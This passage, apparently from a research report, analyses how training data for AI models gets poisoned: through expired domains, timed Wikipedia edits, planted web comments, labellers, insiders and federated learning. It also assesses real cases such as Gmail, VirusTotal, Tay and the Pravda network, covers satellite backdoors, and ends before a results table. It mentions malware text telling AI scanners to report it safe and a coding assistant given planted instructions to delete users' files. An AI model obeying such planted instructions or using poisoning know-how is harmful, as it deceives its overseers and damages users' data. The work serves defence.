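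Researchers tested this kind of poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. For the label "apple", for example, they picked 1,000 captions that mentioned apples and belonged to pictures on domains that were available to buy. They replaced those pictures with copies of a single unrelated one, so that a model would learn to call it an apple. This worked for six of ten labels. In ten more tests, they tried to make a safety filter classify a harmless picture as obscene, and succeeded nine times. Each test poisoned 0.00025% of the dataset. All these results come from a single trained model, though, and a developer who removed duplicate pictures before training would presumably have caught poison this crude.

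Cryptographic hashes block this attack. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. If a dataset lists the hash of every original picture, the user's software can discard any picture that no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six datasets now come with hashes. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program most people use to download such datasets.

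Honest websites also resize and recompress their images, which changes the hashes. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who checks hashes therefore loses most of the data to guard against an attack that may never have happened. The researchers looked for signs of it in two datasets and found one suspicious domain, where a speculator was serving advertisements. Unsurprisingly, checking remains optional, and three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

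The paper's reviewers complained that the attack works only on datasets without standard protections. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them.

### Timed edits to Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so a false statement added at a random time will probably be gone before the next dump. An attacker can improve the odds by editing an article just before the dump reaches it. Editors may correct the article soon afterwards, but the dump keeps the false version for good. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

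At the time of the study, Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, made a copy of the English edition, called a dump, twice a month. Several programs copied the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, at about the same pace each time, so an article copied five hours into one dump would probably be copied five hours into the next. Most predictions based on this pattern were right to within about 30 minutes. The researchers also had to estimate the true copying times from the edits that appeared in each dump, which added up to 27 minutes of uncertainty on average.

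They also measured how quickly editors react, using the editors' comments to find which edits over an 18-month period undid an earlier change. About 32% of these reversals came more than an hour after the original edit.

The estimate of 6.5% combines the two measurements. For each article, the researchers calculated the chance that a malicious edit would be in place when the program copied it. To be cautious, they required the edit to come before the earliest moment at which the program could have copied the article and to survive until the latest. The estimate is the average of these chances with the best choice of lead time.

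This figure is a success rate for edits, although Carlini and colleagues describe it as the share of Wikipedia's articles that an attacker could poison. It would equal that share only if someone vandalised every article, and the researchers acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would probably prevent that. Hershkovitz gives the figure as 6–7% of Wikipedia's "tokens", which is less accurate still, since a malicious edit may change only one sentence. An attacker targeting a few articles could expect about one edit in 15 to get through, and could repeat failed attempts at the next dump. The estimate also covers only edits that somebody reverses, and an attacker would not need to time a subtle falsehood that no editor notices, because it would still be there when the dump was made.

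When the researchers repeated the analysis for Wikipedia editions in 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a given page will be copied. Datasets in many languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. They reported the weakness to Wikimedia, whose researchers acknowledged it, and suggested two remedies. One is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, an attacker who can't predict the order would fail about 90% of the time. The other is to hold each dump back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. 50% of corrections arrive within five minutes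 and about 90% within a day.

Wikimedia (2026) stopped producing the mid-month dump in January 2026, which halves an attacker's opportunities, and introduced a new export system. It kept the older process for the file of current articles, and its announcement included neither remedy. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the engineers' planning page, gives guaranteed service levels as the reason for the change. In April 2026 Wikimedia Enterprise, the organisation's commercial data service, added a "Revertrisk" field to its feeds from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. Customers could use it to hold back doubtful edits.

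### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Graf and colleagues studied a way to poison text from the rest of the web, in which an attacker uses software to post comments on thousands of sites. Propagandists already do this to influence human readers, but the attacker posts the comments so that crawlers will collect them for training sets.

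Most of these comments would never reach a model, and the researchers developed an analysis called HalfLife to estimate how many would. It multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

The chance that a poisoned comment reaches a training set depends on how likely it is that a crawled page has a place for comments, that a comment on such a page survives text extraction, and that the page then gets through the filters.

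To measure the first, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl for signs of comment software. For the other two, they replaced real comments in archived pages with poisoned ones, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3. The results work out as follows for every 100,000 pages in the crawl:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
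| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The overall chance is therefore about 0.13%. An attacker who tried pages at random would need to visit roughly 190,000 of them to place 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor. But an attacker can choose pages that have comments, where about 4% of attempts get through, so about 6,300 comments would be enough.

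Even that comparison overstates the attacker's power. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a comment of 37.5 words is perhaps 50 tokens, so a page with a short comment on it is only weakly comparable to one of those poisoned documents.

The 3.4% also overstates the attacker's access, because it includes sites where the attacker would need an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, 84,429 (23%) accepted comments from people without an account. Graf and colleagues didn't report how survival varied between types of site, but if those pages survive filtering as often as the others, the chance falls from 0.13% to about 0.03%. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, was on 85% of the pages with comments. About a fifth of its pages let anyone comment without an account, compared with about 6% for Facebook's comment tool and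 5% for Disqus, another comment service. The researchers never posted on a live site, so their estimate leaves out the effect of moderators and spam filters, which would lower it further.

They argue that speakers of less common languages face a greater risk, because an attacker could more easily saturate a small body of text. This is plausible and fits the pattern on Wikipedia, but they tested only an English pipeline. Its language filter removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, so a developer who keeps other languages might let more poison through.

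The wording of the comment seems to matter less than the page it appears on. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with poisoned ones. The researchers had a language model revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed, but the pass rate didn't improve significantly.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes backdoors much more often than propaganda. When Graf and colleagues tried it, the claim that one company was better than another remained in 65% of documents. Gibberish remained in about 1%, and in documents meant to unlock harmful answers, the trigger remained in 7%.

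Advertisements turned out not to give attackers a way into training sets, even though they also put outsiders' words on other people's pages. Websites usually load them separately from the main text. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, and none of the text they could extract from the slots came from an advertiser.

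Developers could keep out poison posted in comments by removing comments during text extraction, but they would also lose useful discussions. They could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Site owners can require accounts and limit how often anyone posts.

### Text from a site's own owner

An attacker with a website can publish text on it without anyone's permission, and no moderator will remove it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced text from such sites into a training set. The text came from website owners who object to AI companies' crawlers and feed them machine-generated nonsense or text with deliberate errors.

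Common Crawl contained output from three of the eight such sites that Reddit users had disclosed. It stored 564 distinct documents from them between January and June 2026. The researchers then searched part of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset made from Common Crawl. The two crawls they checked had captured 36 pages from one of the three sites, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. That rate is close to the 3.0% of the site's archived pages that passed the researchers' reconstruction of FineWeb's filters.

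A single page is a small result, but it confirms that planted text can get through the whole pipeline and that a simulation can predict roughly how much will. However, some pipelines filter out far more than others. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary pages from Common Crawl through three well-known pipelines, 15.3% survived one, 8.7% another and 0.2% the third. The HalfLife estimate comes from one pipeline, so the chance of planted text surviving another developer's filters could be many times higher or lower.

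Code was harder to filter than prose. About two thirds of the code samples from one poisoning service contained errors, yet 93.6% passed the filters of a public code dataset, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. Such datasets come from public repositories, so someone would first have to upload the bad code there. The researchers didn't train a model on this material, so its effect is unknown.

Developers can exclude sites known to serve poison. Filtering out text that matches known poison is less useful, because some of these sites generate a new page for every request.

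### Users, labellers and insiders

Services that learn from their users let outsiders add training data. The contaminated spam reports and malware uploads described earlier both got in this way, and a chatbot that trains on conversations or on ratings of its answers can be poisoned the same way. Hershkovitz cites Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as an example of how quickly users can change the behavior of a system that learns from them. An attacker needs only an account, or many accounts if the service limits the influence of each. Reviewing feedback before training on it prevents most of these attacks, but it also removes much of the advantage of learning from users.

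Companies often pay online workers to label examples, and a dishonest worker can label most items correctly and a chosen few wrongly. Companies usually guard against this by having several people label each item. Suppose three workers label each item, the majority wins, and an attacker controls 5% of the workforce. If the company assigns items at random, the attacker will hold at least two of the three votes on only about 0.7% of them. If workers choose their own items, the attacker's accounts can all pick the same ones and outvote everyone else.

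Hershkovitz cites research in which 25–35% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing marketplace, looked unreliable. Those workers weren't necessarily malicious, but a few deliberate errors would be hard to spot among so much careless work.

An insider could be an employee, a contractor or an intruder with a stolen password. In most laboratory experiments on poisoning, researchers in effect assume an insider, because they put the poison straight into the finished dataset, after any filters. Companies can protect against insiders with ordinary security measures, such as restricting who can change the data and recording every change.

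### Shared files and joint training

Developers routinely download datasets and trained models from public repositories, where an attacker can upload poisoned files. Hershkovitz describes attackers who give a model nearly the same name as a well-known one, as in a demonstration called PoisonGPT. Companies that sell data can also pass poisoned data on to many customers.

Hashes help less here than with expired domains because they prove only that a file is the one its publisher released, and here the publisher may be the attacker. A dishonest publisher could even give different versions to different people. Carlini and colleagues propose exposing this with public logs of each dataset's contents, like those that browsers use to check websites' security certificates.

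In federated learning, any participant can try to poison the shared model. Suppose 100 hospitals train a model together, and a coordinator averages the updates they send. A dishonest hospital can poison its own records, which the coordinator never sees, but its updates count for only a hundredth of the average. It can cancel this dilution by multiplying its updates by 100, which makes the attack a form of model poisoning.

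The coordinator can reject changes that are unusually large or unlike the rest, but researchers have designed malicious changes that look statistically normal. They have also split a trigger among several participants, so that each contributes only a fragment but the shared model learns the whole pattern.

### The routes compared

The last column of the table rates the evidence that each route is open, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack.

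| Route | Access needed | Cost | Persistence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | A domain that the dataset links to | About $60 a year for 0.01% of LAION-400M | While the attacker pays the rent; permanent in copies already downloaded | Strong: real prices and downloads, simulated poison |
| Timed Wikipedia edits | Ability to edit | Little money, many failed edits | Often minutes on the site, permanent in the dump | Moderate: real edit histories, no test edits |
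| Comments | A comment form, often an account | Little money, thousands of posts | Until a moderator deletes them; permanent in archived crawls | Moderate: simulation on real pages |
| Own website | A site that crawlers visit | Hosting | As long as the owner wants | Strong for entry, none for effect on a model |
| User feedback | An account | Low unless the service limits each account | Until the service discards old feedback | Strong for simple filters, thinner for chatbots |
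| Outsourced labelling | Work as a labeller | Low, and the work is paid | As long as the labels stay in use | Indirect: careless labelling is common |
| Insider | A job or a stolen password | Little money, high personal risk | Until somebody audits the data | Indirect: laboratory experiments assume this access |
| Shared datasets and models | An account on a repository | Low | Survives in every copy | Moderate: demonstrated with models |
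| Federated learning | A place in the joint training | Depends on who may join | May fade as honest training continues | Moderate: laboratory attacks |

The routes also differ in how precisely an attacker can target a model. A poisoned web page might end up in the training data of several companies or of none, and the attacker may have to wait for the next generation of models to find out. A labeller or an insider usually knows whose model the data will train and can choose which examples to change.

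## What attackers are known to have done

Attackers have tried several of these routes against live systems. Proving that such an attack worked requires evidence that the attacker deliberately planted data, that a developer trained a model on the data, and that the data changed the model. Most public accounts of real cases establish only that the attacker planted the data.

### Spammers against Gmail

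Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups abused this by regularly reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

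This is label flipping, because the spammers gave false labels to emails they had not altered. They would have needed many Gmail accounts. Bursztein describes a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses, which grew because websites limit how much each one can do.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. If 1,000 accounts each reported 1,000 spam messages as legitimate, they would add a million false labels, and a limit of ten per account would cut that to 10,000. Developers should also run each new filter alongside the old one on the same mail, and test it on a fixed collection of known attacks and ordinary messages before release.

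Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four attempts shifted the filter, or whether Google trained on the false reports before noticing them. Even a successful attempt might have done little, because Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations. Google could see the reports arriving, so the evidence that spammers tried is good, though all of it comes from Google.

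### Ransomware samples on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a file and see how dozens of antivirus products classify it. Security researchers train malware detectors on the uploaded files and their classifications.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, includes a 2020 case reported by the security company McAfee. McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to a batch of files that someone had uploaded within a short time. The files' code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time. Someone had used a program that rewrites code to turn one piece of ransomware into many variants. Several antivirus vendors started to classify the variants as part of that family, although most of the variants wouldn't run.

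According to MITRE, the variants poisoned the dataset that vendors' models use to recognise the family. That may be true, but MITRE's entry doesn't name a vendor, identify a retrained model or describe a later mistake by a detector. Antivirus products also use handwritten rules, so a vendor could have started flagging the files without training a model on them. The entry cites no references, and another database, AVID (2023), repeats its description almost word for word, so it adds no independent confirmation.

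Nobody has identified the uploader, and the motive is unclear. Broken files labelled as ransomware might teach a detector to look for the wrong features. But a criminal who only wanted to find out whether rewritten copies would escape detection could have left the same trail. (In the laboratory, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since made antivirus products label harmless Android apps as malicious, in order to poison detectors trained on those labels.)

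### Tay

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to study conversation with people aged 18 to 24. Tay soon began posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down within a day, apologised, and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". MITRE identifies the attackers as users of 4chan, an anonymous message board.

Tay's behaviour clearly changed, but it is less clear how much of the change came from learning. Users could tell Tay to repeat after them, and it would post whatever they typed. Dictated tweets are not evidence of poisoning, because Tay would have posted them regardless of its training data. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reported that users had dictated some of the offensive tweets and that Tay had generated others itself.

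Tay produced the other abusive messages, according to MITRE, because it used its conversations as training data. Users who made it repeat abuse added that abuse to the data, and Tay began to use similar language with people who hadn't asked for it. If so, this was data poisoning, and it worked within hours. But Microsoft never disclosed the vulnerability. Tay might instead have copied phrases from recent conversations without any change to its parameters, which would be closer to retrieval. Of the cases here, Tay has the best evidence of an effect on the system's output, but nobody outside Microsoft can determine the cause without the company's records.

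### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. About 40 are in Russian and have names that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

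In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to target chatbots instead of people. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. The term now covers planting links in Wikipedia, getting chatbots to cite propaganda when they search the web, and changing what models learn in training. The strength of the evidence for these varies widely.

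**Links in Wikipedia.** Hershkovitz reports more than 1,900 links to the network's sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, most of them in the Russian (922) and Ukrainian (580) editions. A model trained on a Wikipedia dump learns from the text an editor wrote beside a link, not from the linked article. Hershkovitz says some edits also changed the text, for instance by recasting the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an "internal conflict". Such a sentence could enter a training set if it was still there when the dump was made. The link counts don't show how often that happened, or how many links the network added itself and how many came from editors who mistook its sites for real news.

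NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They collected 416 answers by putting 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support a falsehood. Most of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or linked the site to disinformation, but about a third presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports".

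Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. People and chatbots that search the web for such a topic find whatever exists. All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow or obscure questions, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about well-known falsehoods, which reputable outlets had already debunked, produced none.

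They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim to debunk it. These objections are serious, but the critics' own sample is small too. They asked only 13 questions, 32 times each, and a different 13 might have given quite a different percentage. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) published an informal retest that found no Pravda citations. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers.

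The results differ between chatbots, which the overall figures don't show. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers in each city, which works out at 14 of the 21 answers that did so. Yet nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so the citations can't explain most of the errors. Gemini might have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or guessed. Its answers to the same question varied much more than those of the other three chatbots, which fits guessing better than a firmly learned falsehood.

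A data void can still involve manipulation, since anyone who publishes 10,000 articles a day can fill one on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. A Lawfare article argues that some chatbot errors result accidentally from propaganda spreading widely online, while others come from deliberate attempts to corrupt the chatbots. This seems right about the intention, and it's compatible with Alyukov and colleagues' findings about the mechanism.

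Counting Pravda links probably understates how much propaganda chatbots retrieve, because the same claims appear on other sites. *SWARM* (2026) collected 2,183 search results in nine languages, and trained coders marked which ones supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the results that did, because mainstream sites also carried the narratives. Language models were better at spotting these results, but the smaller models often mistook an article about a narrative for one that endorsed it.

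Several reports base claims about training only on the Pravda network's output or on chatbots' answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes such a claim in its headline, although the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to chatbots' "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* claims that developers incorporate the network's content into the training data of major chatbots, but its evidence is NewsGuard's test of their answers. Hershkovitz goes further, writing that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data" because chatbots gave no warning about Pravda content. All of this evidence concerns chatbots' answers, and a chatbot connected to a search engine can give a bad answer without having learned anything from Pravda in training.

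Some of the Pravda network's pages are probably in training sets, since large numbers of them are on the open web. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one team removed domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, before training a multilingual model. The team knew of no earlier language model whose developers had filtered out propaganda in this way. Developers who remove duplicates would probably discard many of the network's pages even without such a filter, because it mostly reposts other people's material.

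To show an effect, researchers would have to find the network's text in a training set, test the resulting model with web search switched off, and compare it with a model trained without that text. The comparison is needed because a model that repeated a Kremlin claim could have learned it from the state media that Pravda copies. The TildeOpen team points out that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so ordinary Russian-language web pages already favor one side without anyone trying to poison a model.

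### Paid promotion

Companies also try to influence what chatbots tell customers. Jason Koebler reported for 404 Media that companies were using Reddit to manipulate ChatGPT and Google's AI search. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites his article, along with a marketing case study about a Reddit campaign that reportedly raised a brand's "LLM visibility".

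A company that posts thousands of paid recommendations to change a model's answers is manipulating retrieval, although the same posts could become training data if a developer later collects them. Whether to call that poisoning depends partly on the definition. The recommendations may contain nothing false, but the company is still planting text to influence a model, as a poisoner does.

### Tampered models and hidden instructions

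Many other cases that people describe as poisoning involve no training data. MITRE labels each of its cases either an incident, meaning that something happened outside a test, or an exercise, usually by security researchers. These are some of the cases most easily confused with data poisoning:

| Case | Status | What someone changed | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Exercise | A language model, so that it gave a false fact | Parameter tampering |
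| Models in exposed storage, 2023 | Exercise | Nothing; researchers found models that outsiders could have replaced | Possible model tampering |
| Malicious models on Hugging Face, 2025 | Incident | Model files, so that loading one gave an attacker control of the computer | Malware |
| "Skynet" malware, 2025 | Incident | A malicious program, by adding text that told AI scanners to report it as safe | Prompt injection |
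| Amazon Q coding assistant, 2025 | Incident | The assistant's software, by adding instructions to delete users' files | Software tampering |
| Poisoned chat templates, 2025 | Exercise | Text packaged with a model, which added hidden instructions to users' requests | Tampering without changing parameters |

A real attacker put malicious files on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. The files got past the site's scanner because the attacker had deliberately damaged them. The scanner had to read a whole file to check it, so the damage kept it from finishing, but the malware ran before the damaged part was reached. This attack doesn't depend on what a model has learned, so the file could contain a good model or no working model at all. When VirusTotal (2025) announced that it would scan files on Hugging Face, it listed tampered model files and data poisoning as separate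 risks.

The other two attacks in the table failed. The researchers who found the "Skynet" malware tested its hidden instructions on several models, and none of them followed the instructions. In the Amazon case, a programming error stopped the instructions from running.

Research findings can later be described as attacks. Researchers at Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 private stores of software exposed to the internet, containing over 1,000 AI models. About 70% of the stores would have let a stranger change their contents. MITRE lists this as an exercise by the company's own researchers, but Trend Micro's account of its submission to MITRE refers to a "real-world data poisoning attack".

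### Who would poison a model, and why

Criminals have the simplest motive, which is to stop a detector from catching them. They also get quick feedback. A spammer can see within hours whether messages are arriving and drop a method that fails. The Gmail attempts fit this pattern. Hershkovitz suggests that criminals could also poison a bank's fraud detector so that it misses illegal payments, but gives no example.

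States may want to influence what people believe or to undermine a rival's trust in its own AI systems, including those used in intelligence work. They can wait years for a result and accept that most of what they plant will have no effect, so poisoning web pages is more attractive to them than to a criminal who needs money quickly. They can also hire contractors, which makes it hard to prove who gave the orders.

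Hershkovitz writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to such contractors and other intermediaries, but the footnote cites surveys, a law journal article and laboratory research such as *BadNets*, and identifies no incident. Claims about state campaigns also call for particular caution because, as Alyukov and colleagues note, the people who run Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. Announcing that Pravda has corrupted the world's chatbots may help its operators exaggerate theirs.

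Insiders usually act from a grievance, or because a rival, a criminal group or a foreign state has recruited them. Hershkovitz expects an angry employee to insert conspicuous errors and a recruited one to insert something subtle that will last. An intruder who steals an insider's access can do either. In 2020 an outside researcher found that anyone could register for a private code repository belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The repository contained passwords to storage that held about 70,000 video samples. MITRE notes that an attacker with access to the training data could have made the system misidentify people, but it doesn't report that anyone altered the data.

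Competitors may want to damage a rival's model or use someone else's model to harm the rival. Bursztein shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. People can attempt this by filing false complaints about the competitor's content. This poisons a model only if Google trains on the complaints. If each complaint just counts against the target, the attack is more like rigging a vote. The same is true of the thousands of one-star reviews that 4chan users left for CNN's app in 2017, which Bursztein also lists under data poisoning.

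Those reviewers and the people who attacked Tay were not trying to make money. Some artists and website owners also poison data to protest against companies that train on their work without permission.

### Is poisoning for sale?

Hershkovitz writes that criminal groups now offer "data poisoning-as-a-service", renting out access to compromised datasets, training systems and models. If that were true, an attacker would no longer need any technical skill, so the quality of the evidence matters.

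The passage names no seller, price or customer. Its footnote cites six works. Three are academic: a survey, a study of attacks on recommendation systems, and the study in which Jagielski and colleagues poisoned the warfarin model. The others are a company's blog post, an article on a website called AI Competence about the "business model" of such services, and a January 2025 post on GovLoop, a site for government employees, whose title predicts that poisoning "could increase". Laboratory research can show that such a service would be possible, but neither that research nor a prediction shows that criminals are selling one.

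Researchers have produced much better evidence of markets for other attacks on AI. Bursztein shows screenshots of services that disguise malware or test it against antivirus products, some with a warranty. MITRE's catalogue includes ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals that makes fake identity documents and matching face videos to open accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. Security researchers identified ProKYC by name and described how it worked.

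Some of what a poisoning attack needs is certainly for sale, including the accounts a spammer would need to send false reports. A seller could easily package these as a service, but the sources Hershkovitz cites don't establish that anyone has. The claim that poisoning is sold as a service should count as a guess until someone documents an offer.

### Why so few cases are known

Even short lists of real poisoning attacks tend to include laboratory research. Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases, but two of them, the warfarin study and the work on expired domains and Wikipedia dumps, were research projects that poisoned no system in use. MITRE separates research from incidents more carefully. By July 2026 its catalogue had nearly 70 case studies, 18 of them marked as incidents. Only two of those 18, Tay and VirusTotal, describe poisoned training data.

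That could mean that poisoning is rare, that victims seldom notice it, or that they notice and keep quiet. The number of publicly known cases depends on all three:

$$\text{known cases} = \text{attacks} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{share disclosed}$$

The number of publicly known attacks alone isn't enough to estimate how many have occurred. For example, if there had been ten attacks, and victims had detected half and disclosed 40% of those, two would be publicly known. Two would also be known if there had been 1,000 attacks, with 1% detected and 20% of those disclosed.

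The best argument that poisoning attacks are rare is that criminals have easier ways to make money. In one incident recorded by MITRE, two people in China used altered videos of faces to get past a tax office's facial recognition system and collected $77 million through fake invoices. In another, a man wearing wigs fooled an identity check in California and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. Neither scheme required planting data and waiting for someone to retrain a model. Alyukov and colleagues likewise point to reports from Google and OpenAI that hostile groups mostly use AI for routine jobs such as translation and writing phishing messages.

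Poor detection is just as plausible an explanation. The attacks on Gmail, VirusTotal and Tay all came to light because they were conspicuous: a flood of false reports, a burst of nearly identical files and a chatbot posting abuse in public. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged would not attract attention in this way. If it did cause a mistake, the developers might well blame the general unreliability of machine learning, because they would have no clean version of the model for comparison.

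Companies have disclosed little about these attacks. Microsoft didn't explain Tay's vulnerability, Google described the attempts on Gmail without saying whether any had worked, and the vendors in the VirusTotal case remain anonymous. Embarrassment may be part of the reason, but disclosure can also help attackers. Bursztein advises defenders to give attackers as little feedback as possible, and a public report that an attack succeeded would be especially useful feedback. Outsiders can't easily investigate for themselves, because most leading AI companies don't publish their training data.

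Researchers can search public datasets for poisoning without anyone's permission. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for poisoning through expired domains and found no clear case. This is weak evidence that such attacks were uncommon, and it doesn't cover other methods or datasets.

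## Hiding from satellite and location systems

Spoofing and camouflage are often mistaken for data poisoning when hackers use them to avoid detection by satellite or GPS systems. Suppose a captain wants to smuggle oil past a coastguard. Broadcasting a false position would be spoofing. Disguising the deck so that software fails to recognise the ship in satellite images would be camouflage, a physical form of evasion attack. The captain would be poisoning data only by corrupting the examples from which the software learned to recognise ships.

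### False signals

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the signals of several satellites. Each signal carries the time at which it left the satellite, and the receiver converts the delay into a distance:

$$\text{distance} = c\,(t_{\text{received}} - t_{\text{sent}})$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond. With signals from at least four satellites, the receiver can solve for its three coordinates and the error in its clock. An attacker who broadcasts imitation signals can choose their delays. Delaying one signal by a microsecond adds about 300 metres to the apparent distance of that satellite, and the right set of delays makes the receiver calculate whatever position the attacker chooses.

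An ordinary receiver does all this with fixed equations. It has no parameters that depend on training data, so there is nothing to poison, and it can give correct positions again once the false signals stop.

Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through a system called AIS, and aircraft do the same through one called ADS-B. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) explains that ADS-B has no security controls, so an attacker could alter aircraft messages or invent aircraft. The attacker would use a software-defined radio, which is cheap and easy to buy. Suppressing an aircraft's messages is less useful on its own, since it leaves an obvious gap in the track.

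Spoofing is well documented outside the laboratory. In June 2017, the captain of a ship near Novorossiysk, a Russian port on the Black Sea, reported that GPS showed the ship at an inland airport. Other ships nearby had the same problem. Tankers carrying sanctioned oil have broadcast false AIS positions to hide where they were loading.

### Camouflage against software

According to Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi's *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022), Czaja and colleagues demonstrated the first evasion attack on satellite images in 2018 by altering a patch of pixels in the middle of each image. Other researchers have since fooled models that analyze radar and infrared images.

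Most of these attacks edit the image file, but somebody on the ground has to change the object itself, for instance by covering it with a printed pattern that confuses a detector. IQT, an American non-profit investor that works with intelligence agencies, tried such patterns on overhead images. The patterns could fool a detector, but a strange bright patch on a runway might attract more attention than the aircraft under it. They were so easy to find that IQT questioned whether they counted as camouflage.

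A cruder disguise appeared in satellite images from 2023, which showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Russia may have had another reason for the tyres, such as protecting the planes from drones.

Descriptions of poisoning often mistakenly include camouflage. Hershkovitz, for example, illustrates "latent poisoning" with researchers who put a sticker on a stop sign, citing a study by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues. But the models in that study had learned from clean data, so the stickers were an evasion attack. The sticky note attack in *BadNets* did depend on poisoning.

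### Backdoors in satellite image classifiers

Ethan Brewer, Jason Lin and Dan Runfola published the first backdoor experiments on satellite images in 2022. The study is also a chapter of Brewer's dissertation, *Deep Learning from Space* (2022). The team used UC Merced, a standard collection of 2,100 overhead photographs in 21 categories such as "harbour" and "runway", and a second dataset of roads rated by quality. They added a 25-pixel-wide white square to the corner of some training images and changed those images' labels.

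The attack success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending heavily on which classes the attacker tried to confuse. *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Islam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later mentions only a "high attack success rate", leaving out the failures. Brewer links the variation partly to features common in satellite images. A white square may be a less distinctive trigger in these images because many already contain white rectangles, such as roofs.

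Dräger and colleagues considered the white square too easy to notice and designed a fainter trigger. They used the wavelet transform, which separates an image's broad shades from its fine detail, to mix the broad shades of a second image into each poisoned one. They left the fine detail unchanged, so roads and buildings stayed sharp and only the overall tint changed slightly. For the second image, they tried an average of ten pictures from different categories and a stack of horizontal slices, one from each of ten pictures.

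They compared these triggers with the white square and with WaNet, an earlier attack that slightly warps the image. Besides UC Merced, they used AID, a collection of 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 categories. Half of each dataset was for training, and the poison rate was 30%, or 315 images from UC Merced and 1,500 from AID. The results for ResNet18, a common image classifier, were:

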